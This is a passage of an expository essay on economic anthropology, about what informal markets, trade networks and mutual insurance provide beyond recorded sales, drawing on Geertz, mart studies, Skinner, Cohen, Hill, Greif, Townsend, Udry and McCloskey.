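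In *The Bazaar Economy*, Geertz (1978) developed the idea using the then-new economics of information. In a bazaar, quality varies from sack to sack, nobody posts prices, and traders guard what they know. A buyer who asks twenty sellers for a price therefore learns little, because each price is for a different thing. Questioning a few sellers closely makes more sense. According to Geertz, buyers do this mainly through bargaining and through what he called clientelization, in which a buyer becomes a regular customer of particular sellers.

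An invented example shows how haggling can produce information. A farmer wants a sack of rice and thinks it equally likely that traders paid 60 or 80 for each sack this week.

1. A trader asks for 110. This tells him almost nothing, because she would start at 110 in either case.
2. He offers 70. If she paid 80, she has to refuse. If she paid 60, she could accept and make 10, but she might hold out for more. Suppose she would hold out 40 percent of the time.
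3. She refuses and lets him walk away. The probability that traders paid 80 rises from 50 percent to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71 percent.
4. A second trader also refuses 70 and lets him go. If she paid the same price as the first and made up her own mind, the probability rises to about 86 percent. He goes back to the first trader and offers 85.

A farmer learns more from a trader's refusal than from her asking price, because she may lose the sale if she is bluffing. If he comes back and offers 85, she learns that he has probably found nothing better. The accounts will show only that one sack sold for 85 and, if somebody kept time, that selling it took an hour.

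A farmer can haggle over a sack of rice, but he finds out only at home whether the rice at the bottom is damp. If the rice is good, he has a reason to go back to the same trader, since he would run the same risk again with a stranger. The trader meanwhile learns whether he complains without cause and whether he pays on time. After a year, they know enough about each other that she can let him take a sack on credit and they can agree on a price in a minute or two, faster than they did at first.

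The anthropologist Sidney Mintz found the same kind of tie in Haiti, where people call it *pratik*. A market woman gives better terms, such as a generous measure or time to pay, to her pratik (a regular customer or supplier) than to a stranger. In return she expects to have a buyer when goods are plentiful and a supplier when they are scarce. The encyclopedia article *Trade and Markets* cites Mintz's 1961 work as evidence that such partnerships exist in peasant marketplaces as well as in places without markets, such as Melanesia, where they are the main channel of trade. A review of the market woman's sales would probably count the generous measure as lost revenue, and it would not record the benefit of having a customer who still buys from her when every stall has too many onions.

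*Trade and Markets* points out a less flattering reason for haggling, which is that it lets sellers make more from unskilled buyers, especially rich ones who think bargaining is beneath them. To that extent, haggling transfers money without informing anybody. Traders' secrecy also creates some of the uncertainty that haggling then reduces. If a district graded its grain and posted the day's prices, an hour of argument over a sack would be mostly wasted. A reviewer who recommended a price board could well be right, though it would not show traders which farmers pay their debts.

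### Company at the livestock mart

Skinner and Geertz described places where most people had few other sources of news or credit. British farmers have telephones and banks, so the livestock auction mart, where they sell cattle and sheep, is a harder test of whether a market still serves any purpose besides trade. The UK has about 142 marts, down from 939 in the 1960s, according to The Press and Journal's *Varied role and importance of livestock marts highlighted in new study*. The University of Exeter's *The Prince’s Countryside Fund*, which summarizes the research project behind that study, attributes the decline largely to changes in transport and the difficulty of using sites in towns.

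For *More than a Mart*, Nye, Winter and Lobley (2020) interviewed 90 people at 17 places that had a mart or used to have one: 42 farmers, 27 auctioneers and mart operators, 15 people from support organizations and 6 others. They also received 37 responses to an online survey of operators and 30 to two public calls for evidence.

Few of the people interviewed socialized outside market day. Those who did knew many others who would go to the mart but would not leave the farm just for company. Some retired farmers went to several marts a week to see people and eat a hot meal. At many marts, the regulars kept an eye on older people and noticed who was missing. One respondent thought the café was probably the most important part of the market. The visiting researcher saw almost nobody in the cafés using a phone.

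Auction managers estimated that 5 to 20 percent of visitors came only for social reasons, which would be 10 to 40 people at a mart with 200 visitors. An AI system that scored marts on sales and commissions would miss these visitors because they neither bought nor sold, unless it also had data on café sales.

Public reports of the estimate left out some of its uncertainty. The University of Exeter announced that "as many as 1 in 5" visitors came for social reasons alone, which is the top of the range, and The Press and Journal reported an estimated one in five. Nobody had counted these visitors, and the managers had an interest in showing that their marts mattered. The Livestock Auctioneers' Association also advised the research team. The managers may still be right, but a reviewer who entered 20 percent in a spreadsheet would be treating a generous guess as a measurement.

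*Nebraska Livestock Sale Barns* (Schlake, 2026) describes a pilot project that surveyed visitors at four auction barns. Sixty percent of participants gave socializing as a reason for attending, and 63 percent had made new friends there. One called the sale barn "the beauty salon of the cowboy world." Participants also said they learned about herd management, market trends and coping with drought.

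The Nebraska figure is much higher than the British one mainly because the question was different. A rancher who comes to sell calves and looks forward to seeing his friends counts towards the 60 percent, but he would not count towards the British figure, which covers only people who come just for company. The British figure is a rough guide to how many people are missing from the sales records, and the Nebraska figure suggests how many of the people in those records also enjoy the company. Neither figure measures how much the company is worth to them. Both studies also drew heavily on people who go to auctions, so they provide little evidence about farmers who find auctions unfriendly or can't get to them.

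In Nebraska, a producer told the researchers that the local farm store doubled its sales on the day of the cattle auction. That increase would appear in the store's accounts rather than the auction's. The figure is one person's estimate, but a reviewer could check it by asking the store.

The company farmers find at a mart depends on its trade. The charity that commissioned the British study warned that marts can provide these benefits only if they succeed commercially (FarmingUK's *Marts help maintain rural community, new report says*). Some farmers have good commercial reasons to stay away. Supermarkets buy from them directly, and after the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001 some became warier of trading cattle and sheep where animals from many farms mix. A farmer who signs a supermarket contract may be better off even after counting the company he loses. But his absence also makes the mart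 a little less worthwhile for everyone who still goes, and he has no reason to take that into account.

### Skinner's forecast

In 1985 Skinner predicted that China's periodic markets would be gone by the end of the century. He expected better roads to let each town draw customers from farther away until it had enough to support permanent shops, and the smaller markets would then close. Rozelle and colleagues tested his theory with a 1996 survey of 207 villages in eight provinces. In each village they asked three local leaders about the markets people used then and in earlier years.

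| National average | 1980 | 1988 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market days in every ten | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Attendance per market day | 5,140 | 8,921 | 12,313 |
| Visits per market in ten days | 20,457 | 38,297 | 62,030 |
| Permanent shops per 100 residents | not given | 0.41 | 0.86 |

Markets grew while shops multiplied and roads improved. Some of the growth after 1980 was recovery, since the government had suppressed many markets in the preceding decades. Leaders' memories of attendance fifteen years earlier also can't have been exact. But the official count of rural markets kept rising too, from 61,337 in 1985 to 82,895 in 1995. Visits grew faster in richer villages than in poorer ones, which fits the part of Skinner's theory in which rising incomes create more trade.

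Skinner's prediction about transport held up much less well. Railways made no detectable difference. Markets were busier where more buses passed, and heavy bus traffic began to slow their growth in only one set of estimates, at more than 100 buses a day, or about twice the average. There were a few signs that Skinner might just have been early. The total number of markets fell slightly between 1994 and 1995, even though the rural economy was growing fast, and visits had increased more slowly in villages near a railway than in remote ones. But the forecast that periodic markets would disappear by 2000 was wrong. Huang, in an article that cites work from 2021, still describes them as significant in China.

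Rural markets survived partly because the rules held back their competitors. When Rozelle and colleagues interviewed traders and shopkeepers at 16 markets in 1997, they found that shops paid about 15 percent of their sales in tax, while stallholders paid less than 1 percent because officials could not easily monitor their sales. Land for shops was scarce and expensive, and banks seldom lent to small private businesses. People may also have come for the teahouses and the gossip, but the survey did not cover social life. A market's survival is poor evidence that it has valuable unrecorded functions.

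Growth may have weakened some of those functions. By 1995 the average market day drew over 12,000 people, more than the population of one of Skinner's typical marketing communities. Lin could recognize nearly everyone because the same few thousand people met again and again. A farmer in a crowd of 12,000 has more sellers to choose from, but he is probably surrounded by strangers. This is an inference from the attendance figures, since the survey didn't count acquaintances. If it is right, a reviewer who used attendance to measure a market's social value would score the market higher even as its customers knew less about one another.

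### What moved and what disappeared

The market services that moved elsewhere were mostly ones that somebody could provide deliberately. By the 1990s private traders were going door to door in almost every Chinese village to buy grain. A farmer could sell his crop without going to town, though he also missed whatever he would have heard there. Township officials now collected stall fees, and when Rozelle and colleagues asked who managed the smaller, more remote markets, the most common answer was "no one!" Country Studies' *Community Structure* describes how the gentry who had once explained government policy to villagers lost that role in the 1950s, when the new state set out to reach the villages directly.

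Matchmaking had never depended entirely on the market. Country Studies reports that nearly all brides still came from another settlement and that go-betweens travelled from village to village to arrange the marriages. A go-between could therefore work without a teahouse, although she may have had fewer families to choose from. While the state suppressed rural markets, most peasants had little reason to go to town regularly and fewer chances to deal with people from other villages. Their social contacts widened again after the markets revived in the 1980s. The country's rules on migration and farming changed in the same years, so the revival was only part of the cause.

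In Britain, some services moved along with the marts. Of the mart operators who answered the survey, 33 percent said their mart had recently moved to a new site, and only 30 percent still ran a traditional one in a town centre. Nye and colleagues found that many of the large new sites had brought in hairdressers, accountants and feed stores to replace what farmers used to find in town. Some farmers missed the town, while others preferred the easier access and better buildings. A review that considers only whether to keep or close a mart would overlook relocation, which many operators chose.

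Companionship is the function least likely to have moved elsewhere when a mart closed. A hairdresser can rent a room at the new site because farmers will pay for haircuts, but nobody is paid to notice that an old man has missed two sales in a row. The regulars who notice come to sell sheep. If they switch to supermarket contracts, they can still phone him, but the interviews suggest that many farmers seldom see one another except on business.

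## How kinship trade networks make promises reliable

People who meet at the same market every few days can watch one another, but a trader who sends goods to a distant town can't see what happens to them. In the eleventh century, a merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, could avoid a sea voyage by having an agent in Palermo sell his goods. But the agent could sell them at a good price, report a poor one and keep the difference. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, point out that a similar problem arises whenever one side of a deal has to go first. If the merchant expects the agent to cheat, he won't send the goods, and both men miss a profitable deal.

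A good court could make an agent who cheats pay. Where courts are missing, far away or hostile, a kinship trade network can partly replace them. Its members tell each other who has cheated and refuse to deal with him. His family's reputation suffers too, which gives his relatives a reason to restrain him and strangers a reason to trust him. In the 1020s or 1030s, an agent called Musa ben Hisda learned that the merchant he worked for had believed bad stories about him, and he protested that the merchant knew "my lineage."

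This is also how trade credit works without collateral. The grain trader in the credit-scoring example pledges nothing when she takes sacks from her wholesaler. She has a reason to pay because she will need more grain next month, and if she doesn't pay, other wholesalers will hear about it and may also refuse to supply her.

### When honesty pays

Economists describe this threat with a calculation. Suppose an agent can gain 50 by cheating once, and he earns 10 more each season in the network than he could outside it. If he cheats, he gets the 50 now but loses the 10 in every later season.

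His choice depends on his patience, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payment of 1 next season is worth δ to him today, and a payment of 1 the season after is worth δ². His δ is low if he needs money urgently or expects to leave the trade soon. If he cheats, he gives up future income worth 10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10δ/(1 − δ) to him today.

For any one-time gain g and seasonal profit v, honesty pays if δv/(1 − δ) is at least g. Rearranging gives the condition

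δ ≥ g/(g + v).

With g = 50 and v = 10, δ must be at least 50/60, or 0.83.

If an outside platform offers 6 a season to anyone, including known cheats, the advantage of staying in the network falls from 10 to 4, and the threshold rises to 50/54, or 0.93. For an agent whose δ is 0.9, expulsion used to cost 90 in future income and now costs only 36. He has become a bad risk although his character has not changed, and the platform's accounts would show only a new customer. Rival coffee mills in Rwanda put similar pressure on deals between mills and farmers. The platform would not weaken the threat of expulsion if it first asked the network about him and turned cheats away.

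The calculation assumes that news is fast and accurate. If the network takes five extra seasons to find out, expulsion still costs the agent with δ = 0.9 about 53, which is more than he gains by cheating, provided he doesn't cheat anyone else in the meantime. With a sixth season of delay, it costs about 48, and cheating becomes profitable. False news does more damage than slow news. Suppose an honest agent has a 10 percent chance each season of losing his place because of a false accusation. His effective patience falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which is below the threshold.

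In *The Maghribi traders*, the economist Greif (2012) explains why merchants who had lost nothing would refuse to hire a skilled agent who cheated someone else, without assuming any loyalty to the victim. If no one else will hire a known cheat, he has little future income to lose by cheating again, so a new employer would have to pay him more to keep him honest than he would pay an agent with a clean record. Merchants have this reason to refuse the cheat only while they expect one another to refuse him too. If they expect only the victim and his friends to do so, the cheat has almost as much to lose as any other agent, and other merchants may as well employ him.

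### Cattle on credit in Ibadan

The anthropologist Abner Cohen observed such a system in Ibadan, in south-western Nigeria, in the early 1960s. Hausa dealers brought about 75,000 cattle a year from the northern savanna and sold them to the city's Yoruba butchers. Buyers and sellers were strangers, yet every sale was on credit, according to Cohen's *The Social Organization of Credit in a West African Cattle Market* (1965).

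Visiting cattle dealers could sell on credit to butchers they did not know because they trusted their landlords. The landlords were Hausa men settled in Ibadan. In 1963 twelve of them were in the cattle trade, with 52 middlemen working for them. A landlord housed a visiting dealer, had a middleman sell his animals, and guaranteed that the butcher would pay. If the butcher defaulted, the landlord had to compensate the dealer in monthly instalments, under a ruling by the chief of the market. A landlord who failed to do so risked losing all his dealers.

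The landlords protected themselves by watching the butchers constantly. If a butcher stayed away for three or four days, they became suspicious. Their clerks and servants exchanged news every day about how much each butcher owed, so no butcher could run up debts with several landlords at once. If a butcher defaulted, all the landlords refused to sell to him, and he could not buy elsewhere because Hausa traders controlled the region's other cattle markets and cooperated closely. He would also lose his expensive licence if he failed to slaughter at least one animal a week, so even this informal system relied partly on a formal rule.

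As Muslims, the dealers did not in principle charge interest, but they charged higher prices for animals sold on credit. An animal that sold for £20 to £40 on credit cost £1 to £3 less in cash. A butcher who paid £30 for an animal with a cash price of £28 was in effect paying about 7 percent for a loan of a few weeks.

A literate assistant recorded the details of sales in a register, which the landlords used as a reminder. The buyers neither checked nor confirmed the entries, so the register would have been weak evidence in court. The landlords had several reasons for avoiding the courts anyway, though they often gave only one: "After all these are Yoruba courts." Judging from Cohen's description of the register, an AI system with access to it could have added up the butchers' debts but would have found nothing about why they paid them.

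Other ties gave the Hausa more to lose by cheating one another. They often fostered children, and the great majority belonged to the Tijaniyya, an Islamic order whose members prayed together and tended to cooperate in many other ways. Cohen's later book, *Custom & Politics in Urban Africa*, describes how Hausa migrants used customs and ceremonies to build an informal political organization that also protected their trade monopolies. The close ties that make credit safe for members can therefore also exclude outsiders from trade.

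The butchers could act together as well. In Abeokuta in 1963, some Hausa landlords began slaughtering cattle and selling the meat themselves. The local butchers stopped paying their debts and paralysed the market for about five weeks, until both sides accepted arbitration by the Hausa chief of Ibadan, who ruled that landlords must not slaughter. In normal times, the butchers paid partly because the arrangement also protected their own trade.

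### The landlord's other income

Landlords were common across much of West Africa. Hill (1965), in *Landlords and Brokers*, defines a landlord as a settled stranger who makes a business of housing travelling traders and helping them sell and store their goods. She cites Cohen's figure of 285 landlords in Ibadan alone for the trade in kola nuts, which people chew as a stimulant. Traders often sold kola outside the markets, so researchers knew much less about how it changed hands.

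A landlord might give his guests three free meals a day for several weeks. He also kept their money safe. In Ibadan, landlords' wooden chests often held several thousand pounds, protected by amulets and trusted guards. Most markets had no storage, so traders left goods at his house too. Hill quotes a French traveller's account of Timbuktu from the 1890s, in which the landlord told his guest the current prices, whether goods were scarce, and the standing of any customer who came forward. His reports on customers served as a kind of credit check, and he would still be in town if one proved wrong.

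When Hill asked landlords how they could afford all this, they always said the commission on sales was their only payment. In Ibadan the buyer paid a commission of 13 shillings a head, of which the landlord kept about 7. In Kumasi, in what is now Ghana, the whole commission was only 5 shillings. Hill did not believe such small sums explained how successful landlords became rich. Men who loaded passengers onto lorries admitted sharing their takings with landlords who sent them departing guests. Buyers gave landlords money as thanks for arranging transport on credit. Landlords also traded on their own account, and Hill was sure they often profited from buyers in less open ways, such as charging a hidden commission or passing on to the guest less than the buyer had paid.

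A reviewer who knew only the commission would therefore miss most of what the landlord did and much of what he cost. The dealer probably paid for some of those free dinners by accepting a lower price for his cattle. He may still have got a good deal, but no one could tell from the market's records. Middlemen in Bangladesh's edible-oil trade also supplied credit alongside their more visible services, which mattered when the government banned these middlemen.

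### Where the guarantee broke down

In Kumasi the landlords had stopped guaranteeing credit by the time Hill visited in 1964. The system seems to have collapsed in the previous ten years, when a new cattle market opened on the outskirts.

| | Ibadan | Kumasi |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle sold in a year | about 75,000 | 61,000 |
| Cattle landlords | 12 | about 40 |
| Landlords' origins | Hausa | mostly Mali and Upper Volta |
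| Main buyers | butchers from the city | butchers and traders from elsewhere |
| Who guaranteed buyers' credit | the landlord | nobody |

Kumasi sold fewer cattle than Ibadan, so the volume of trade alone can't explain the difference. Hill thought it mattered more that only about a quarter of the cattle were slaughtered in the city. Most buyers took their animals away, and the landlords could not have these buyers watched from day to day as the Ibadan landlords watched local butchers. The landlords also came from several countries and found it hard to share risks. This fits the argument in *Balkanization and Assimilation* that group punishment secures cooperation in small, homogeneous groups but works poorly when extended to a larger population.

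The Kumasi market kept going without the guarantee. Dealers bought cattle and resold them within three days, giving several weeks' credit to customers they knew. If a customer failed to pay, a dealer might go to court, though very reluctantly. Hill believed that large butchers and traders bought a considerable share of the cattle directly, usually for cash, because a minority of butchers had grown richer. Six men from Gao, in Mali, used no landlord. They crowded into a hired room and sold directly to the butchers.

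Hill visited the market only eleven times and called her knowledge of it very superficial. She could not measure how many sales were for cash, and she did not follow what happened to butchers whom the dealers did not trust. Many of Kumasi's butchers were very poor, and some could not afford a whole animal. They may have lost access to credit when the guarantee ended, or they may never have had much. Her account still gives a reviewer some reason to doubt that trade must end when a network no longer provides this guarantee, because cash, smaller lenders and courts partly replaced it.

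### Is shared ancestry necessary?

Janet Landa, an economist from the Chinese diaspora, thought that ethnicity itself helped traders enforce contracts cheaply. As a doctoral student in 1969, she wondered why Hokkien-speaking Chinese middlemen dominated the marketing of rubber from small Malay producers in Singapore and West Malaysia, according to Eggertsson's (2017) review of her work.

In *Ethnic Based Trade Revisited*, Landa (2017) summarizes the theory by describing the "ethnically homogeneous middleman group" as a low-cost, informal provider of club goods, which are benefits available only to members. Her main example is contract enforcement. When the law offers little protection, a trader needs to know whom he is dealing with. A Hokkien dealer choosing between two unknown buyers might lend to the one who spoke his dialect, because he would know whom to ask about the man and whom to complain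 to afterwards. Shared identity makes buyers easier to check, even if Hokkien traders are no more honest than anyone else.

The theory explains why such a group could do well, but a group's success is weak evidence for the theory. Traders from one community may also dominate a market because they arrived early or had more capital. The group also does not always exist before the trade. Lovejoy, in *The Kambarin Beriberi*, objects that Cohen and others obscured the history of West African trading diasporas by calling them ethnic. Not all Hausa traded kola. The Kambarin Beriberi were a specialized group of Hausa kola traders in the nineteenth century who consciously developed their own corporate identity. If traders can build a common identity while they trade, a network that a reviewer takes for an ancient custom may be a fairly recent business arrangement.

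In Ibadan, Hausa dealers also lent across ethnic lines, to Yoruba butchers. The landlords mainly shared information about the borrowers and a willingness to refuse them. A network can therefore make outsiders' promises reliable if its members control something the outsiders need.

Middlemen in the same place may also work differently. For *The Autumn Harvest* (2011), the sociologist Zhou repeatedly visited a township in northern China between 2004 and 2010, including during three harvest seasons. The harvest brought large companies, middlemen, local elites and peasant households into close contact. Zhou found that the form of the deal, its timing and the relationships behind it varied from crop to crop. Grapes needed so much work that many people stayed at home to grow them, whereas most young people in the corn-growing villages had left for jobs in the cities. A middleman's reputation probably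 spreads differently in a village full of working adults than in one where many families are away, though this is an inference. A reviewer who scored "rural middlemen" as a single category would average arrangements that have little in common.

### The Maghribi traders and the courts

The Maghribi traders are the best-known and most disputed historical example of a trade network. They were Jewish merchants from the western part of the Muslim Mediterranean. Historians know about them mainly from the Cairo Geniza, a storeroom in a Fustat synagogue for old writings that might contain the name of God. It held hundreds of merchants' letters from the eleventh century.

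Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the Maghribi traders formed a "coalition." Merchants hired agents from within the group, and an agent who cheated one of them could expect the others to stop hiring him. The World Bank opened its 2002 *World Development Report* with the Maghribis, as a lesson for countries with weak courts.

Edwards and Ogilvie replied that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition existed. They pointed out that Maghribis used Jewish courts, and sometimes Muslim ones, to register partnerships and collect debts. One merchant had a court certify his late partner's letters and made three copies. The historian Moshe Gil, who published the main collection of these letters, concluded that business associations generally rested on a deed drawn up by a court. Maghribis also formed partnerships with Muslims, whom the coalition could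 not have punished in the same way.

They also doubted that news travelled well enough. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders' letters are full of complaints about false rumours, and a trader in Palermo named Khalluf told a partner that he would never have joined him "had I listened to what people say." The system could have survived delays of a year or so if traders were patient, but unreliable accusations are a more serious problem.

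Greif replied that he had never claimed the Maghribis did without courts, but he thought courts could rarely make a distant agent behave honestly. By his count, his critics' references contained at most four disputes between Maghribi merchants and agents that went to a Jewish court, and none that went to a Muslim one. In one case, two men started a partnership in about 1075 without a legal contract. One then avoided the other for years, and the other took legal steps only in 1085, after hearing that his partner was in Fustat. Greif also counted six to ten Muslim agents and partners in those references, out of at least 550 associates in the underlying letters, or less than 2 percent.

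Greif relied on a handful of letters for evidence that traders punished cheats collectively. Abun ben Sadaqa, in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzling money from a Maghribi elder. Abun wrote to a former associate, saying that the associate was ashamed to receive his letters. Edwards and Ogilvie thought the accusation had been made in a court of law, but Greif says the word in the letter, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. Yahya ben Musa complained that after a merchant accused him, people who owed him money conspired to keep it. Because other traders held much of a trader's capital, it could serve as a bond for his honesty.

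Abun's case also supports part of the objection. Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abun cleared his name but afterwards had little success in keeping or extending his circle of associates. The sanction kept hurting him after he had answered the charge. A court might have made the same mistake, but it could have announced that the matter was closed, which is what Yahya wanted a court to do.

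The two sides eventually moved closer together than their language suggests. According to Greif's timeline in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, which favours his own side, Edwards and Ogilvie in 2008 called the legal system the main way Maghribis enforced contracts. In the abstract of their published article, they accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped with enforcement. Greif accepts that courts dealt with debts and accounts and made misconduct public. Goldberg (2012) describes the same merchants using both gossip and legal mechanisms. The two sides still disagree mainly about how far punishment extended beyond a cheat's own associates and how much the courts contributed. Greif's numbers make it hard to believe that lawsuits did most of the enforcing, but a few letters cannot show that the whole group acted together.

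The dispute weakens the claim that networks can replace courts much more than the claim that reputation makes promises more reliable. The Maghribis are weak evidence that a country can do without good courts, and also for Greif's larger theory that their collectivist culture, in contrast to Genoese individualism, shaped later economic development. The more modest claim about reputation has better support from Ibadan, where Cohen could watch and question the landlords, although that is one market in one period.

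In Helmke and Levitsky's terms, the Maghribi network was substitutive if Greif is right and closer to complementary if Edwards and Ogilvie are. The distinction matters to a reviewer because ending a network does less harm if its members can turn to a court that works. To find out whether they can, asking traders what they would do if a partner three hundred miles away stopped answering their letters would be more informative than counting lawsuits. As Greif notes, there may be few lawsuits because the court deters cheating or because it is useless.

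## How relatives and neighbours insure one another

A grain trader in northern Nigeria has two cousins who would cover her debt if her lorry broke down. Their promise reassures her wholesaler and also protects her, since a breakdown could otherwise put her out of business. Relatives and neighbours pool risk through many promises of this kind.

### What steadiness is worth

Suppose two farming households each earn 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely, and one household's luck doesn't affect the other's. Each can live on what it earns, or they can pool their incomes and split the total evenly. Each household averages 70 either way, so sharing changes only how much its income varies from year to year.

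To put a value on steady income, economists often assume that a family's well-being rises with the logarithm of its income, so going from 40 to 80 helps as much as going from 80 to 160. They can then calculate the guaranteed income the family would find as good as its risky one.

1. A household on its own has an average log income of ½ ln 100 + ½ ln 40 = ln 63.2. It would swap its prospects for a sure 63.2.
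2. If two households share, each gets 100 when both do well, 40 when both do badly, and 70 when their luck differs. The chances are a quarter, a quarter and a half.
3. The average is now ¼ ln 100 + ½ ln 70 + ¼ ln 40 = ln 66.5, so sharing is as good as a sure 66.5.

Sharing is therefore worth 3.3 a year to each household, although it adds nothing to the harvest. Each would give up nearly 5 percent of its income to keep the arrangement, since 66.5 less 5 percent is about 63.2. Members usually do give something up, if only the time they spend visiting one another. The last column of the table is for households that give up the equivalent of 3 percent of their income.

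| | Alone | Sharing | Sharing at a cost of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 70 | 70 | 67.9 |
| Equivalent sure income | 63.2 | 66.5 | 64.5 |

The households are still better off, but a reviewer who compares average incomes sees only a loss of 2.1. More accurate production figures would not help, because the benefit doesn't appear in the average. The reviewer would have to track what the same households consumed through good and bad years.

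Sharing with one other household brings about half of the possible gain. If ten households share, the equivalent sure income rises to 69.3, and it can never exceed 70. The logarithm may understate the benefit for people close to hunger. If a family needs 50 to eat properly, it goes short in half of years on its own and in a quarter if it shares with one other household.

### Three villages in southern India

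Counting gifts is a poor way to measure how much insurance a village has, because a family that receives none may be borrowing from a shopkeeper, eating stored grain or selling a bullock. *Risk and Insurance in Village India* (Townsend, 1994) therefore measures how much a family's consumption falls when its income falls, regardless of how the family copes.

If villagers insured one another fully, it would be as though they piled up all their grain and divided it by a fixed rule. Everyone would eat less when the pile was small, but nobody would eat less just because his own field had failed. In a simplified form, Townsend estimated

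household consumption = a fixed amount + β × average village consumption + ζ × the household's own income.

Under full insurance, β is 1 and ζ is 0. For a household that ate what it earned, β would be 0 and ζ would be 1. The fixed amount can differ between families, so the rich can eat better than the poor every year even in a fully insured village.

Townsend used records from a crop research institute that had followed about 40 households in each of three villages between 1975 and 1984. Farming there was very risky. In Aurepalle, for example, the standard deviation of profit from an acre of castor was as large as the average. But neighbours grew different crops on different soils, so they often had bad years at different times and could gain from sharing.

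He rejected the hypothesis of full insurance because a household's own income affected its consumption, though only slightly. For total income and crop profits, the median estimate of ζ was 0.05 and the highest was 0.14, so a household that lost 100 rupees typically cut its consumption by about 5. The estimates for wages, handicrafts and livestock were higher, with a median of 0.11 and one as high as 0.50. Sickness and unemployment had almost no detectable effect.

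Families might have managed this by saving and borrowing, without help from their neighbours. Interest rates in the villages ran from 18 to 60 percent. In the standard theory of saving, a household that could save and borrow freely at 18 percent would cut its spending by about 15 after a one-time loss of 100, because it would have to repay what it borrowed or lose the interest on what it withdrew. A cut of 5 is much smaller, which suggests something else was helping. But grain in a storeroom earns no interest, so a family that had some could draw on it more freely than the theory implies. Townsend's figures show that people in these villages were fairly well protected, but not how much of the protection came from other people.

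The protection also depended on who needed it. Townsend estimated the effect of total income separately for households with and without land:

| Cut in consumption after losing 100 rupees | Landless households | Farming households |
|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 36 | 4 |
| Shirapur | 11 | 9 |
| Kanzara | 12 | 9 |

Aurepalle's labourers needed public relief, though its farmers needed hardly any. A reviewer who looked only at the figure for the whole village might decide that it needed none.

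Most farmers in Aurepalle and Shirapur did not spread their land evenly across the available crops and soils, though doing so would have reduced their risk. Townsend remarked in passing that this could be "very indirect evidence of insurance," since a man whose neighbours will help him can take the risk of specializing. An adviser unaware of such help might call the farmers careless.

### Loans that depend on both sides' luck

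In northern Nigeria, people built some of this insurance into ordinary loans. In *Risk and Insurance in a Rural Credit Market*, Udry (1994) found that what a borrower owed depended on what had happened to him and to the lender since the loan.

In a made-up example, a farmer might borrow 100 from a neighbour and pay back 110 in a normal year. If his crop fails, the neighbour accepts 90. If the neighbour's crop fails instead, the farmer pays back 125, although nothing has changed on his own farm. The loan moves money towards whichever household has had the worse year.

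Udry estimated two models of these loans, one in which people could enforce the terms perfectly and one in which they had imperfect information and sometimes defaulted. In both, the payments that depended on luck were large enough to matter, but the households did not fully pool their risks.

A credit-scoring system could easily misread these repayments, treating the payment of 90 as a partial default and the payment of 125 as a sign of a loan shark. This is an inference, since Udry studied the loans and not how a scoring system would treat them. Data on both sides' harvests would explain both payments, but a formal lender has little reason to record the harvest of the person who made the loan.

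### Strips of land

A farmer can also insure himself, and his precautions may look like bad management. Across much of medieval Europe, a peasant's land lay in narrow strips scattered across the large open fields around the village. On the plains of Scania, in southern Sweden, a single farm typically had 50 to 100 strips. Later reformers complained about the time people wasted walking between them.

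McCloskey (1991) argued in *The Prudent Peasant* that peasants scattered their land to avoid risk. Heavy rain might ruin the strips in a hollow but spare those on a ridge. By her earlier estimates, a farm in one block had a 10.8 percent chance each year of losing at least half of its normal harvest, after setting aside seed, compared with 7.5 percent for a scattered farm. Scattering reduced output by about 10 percent.

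Scattering fields still makes farmers less efficient today. *The role of risk mitigation in production efficiency*, by Larochelle and Alwang, found that potato growers in the Bolivian Andes were less efficient if they had more fields within an area or fields farther from home. The paper set out to measure how much efficiency farmers gave up to reduce their risk. A reviewer who calculated the same scores without considering risk would tell the farmers to consolidate their fields.

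That might not be bad advice, because the evidence that scattering works well as insurance is weak. McCloskey had no harvest records from peasant farms, so she used 15 years of yields from 40 demesnes, farms that lords ran for themselves, and assumed that yields differed between strips as much as they did between demesnes.

Nyström (2018), in *Scattered land, scattered risks?*, had much better data from the records of a tax that entitled vicars in parts of Scania to every thirtieth sheaf. These records show how each farm's harvest changed from year to year. Nyström used more than 45,000 harvests from about 1,700 farms and counted a harvest as a disaster if it was at least 30 percent below the average of the surrounding years. Between 1810 and 1846, open-field farms had disasters in 6.6 percent of years, and enclosed farms, which had their land in one block, had them in 7.2 percent. Scattering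 therefore prevented about one disaster in twelve, compared with almost one in three by McCloskey's estimates.

The logarithm gives a rough idea of what this protection was worth. The standard deviation of a farm's harvest was 18.5 percent of the average on open fields and 21.7 percent on enclosed land. The gain from the steadier harvest is about half the difference between the squares of these numbers, (0.217² − 0.185²)/2, or 0.6 percent of income. Families had to cover seed and rent even in poor years, so what they had left varied proportionally more than the harvest did. But even if these costs doubled the variation, the gain would be about 2.6 percent, well short of 10 percent.

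Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Scattering as insurance* reworked McCloskey's analysis with fuller data and found that even very cautious peasants would almost never have chosen to scatter their land. *New Evidence for an Old Controversy* used grain output from plots in two French villages between 1701 and 1790 and found that scattering gave farmers relatively little protection. Growing several crops, which the three-field rotation already required, protected them more.

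Peasants may have scattered their land mainly for reasons other than insurance, and Nyström describes two that historians have proposed. Carl Dahlman thought the strips kept the village's shared pasture together, because a farmer with dozens of tiny plots could hardly fence off his land and withdraw. Stefano Fenoaltea thought they spread out the work, since crops on different soils ripened on different days. The strips could have done both, or the loss of output could have been much smaller than McCloskey believed.

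English peasants had other kinds of insurance. *The Prudent Village* (Richardson 2005) points to fraternities, which protected their members against everyday dangers, and to customary poor laws, which moved resources to unlucky villagers. Farmers with a surplus helped because they expected help in return. A reviewer who valued the strips as if they were the village's only protection would have overestimated what people would lose by giving them up.

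### Beads and cattle

The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, also known as the !Kung, insured themselves by having somewhere else to live. Wiessner's *Connecting the connected* describes a practice called *hxaro*, in which two people exchanged gifts over many years. One might give a string of beads and receive something of roughly equal value much later. Someone keeping a ledger of these gifts would find that hardly anyone gained by them.

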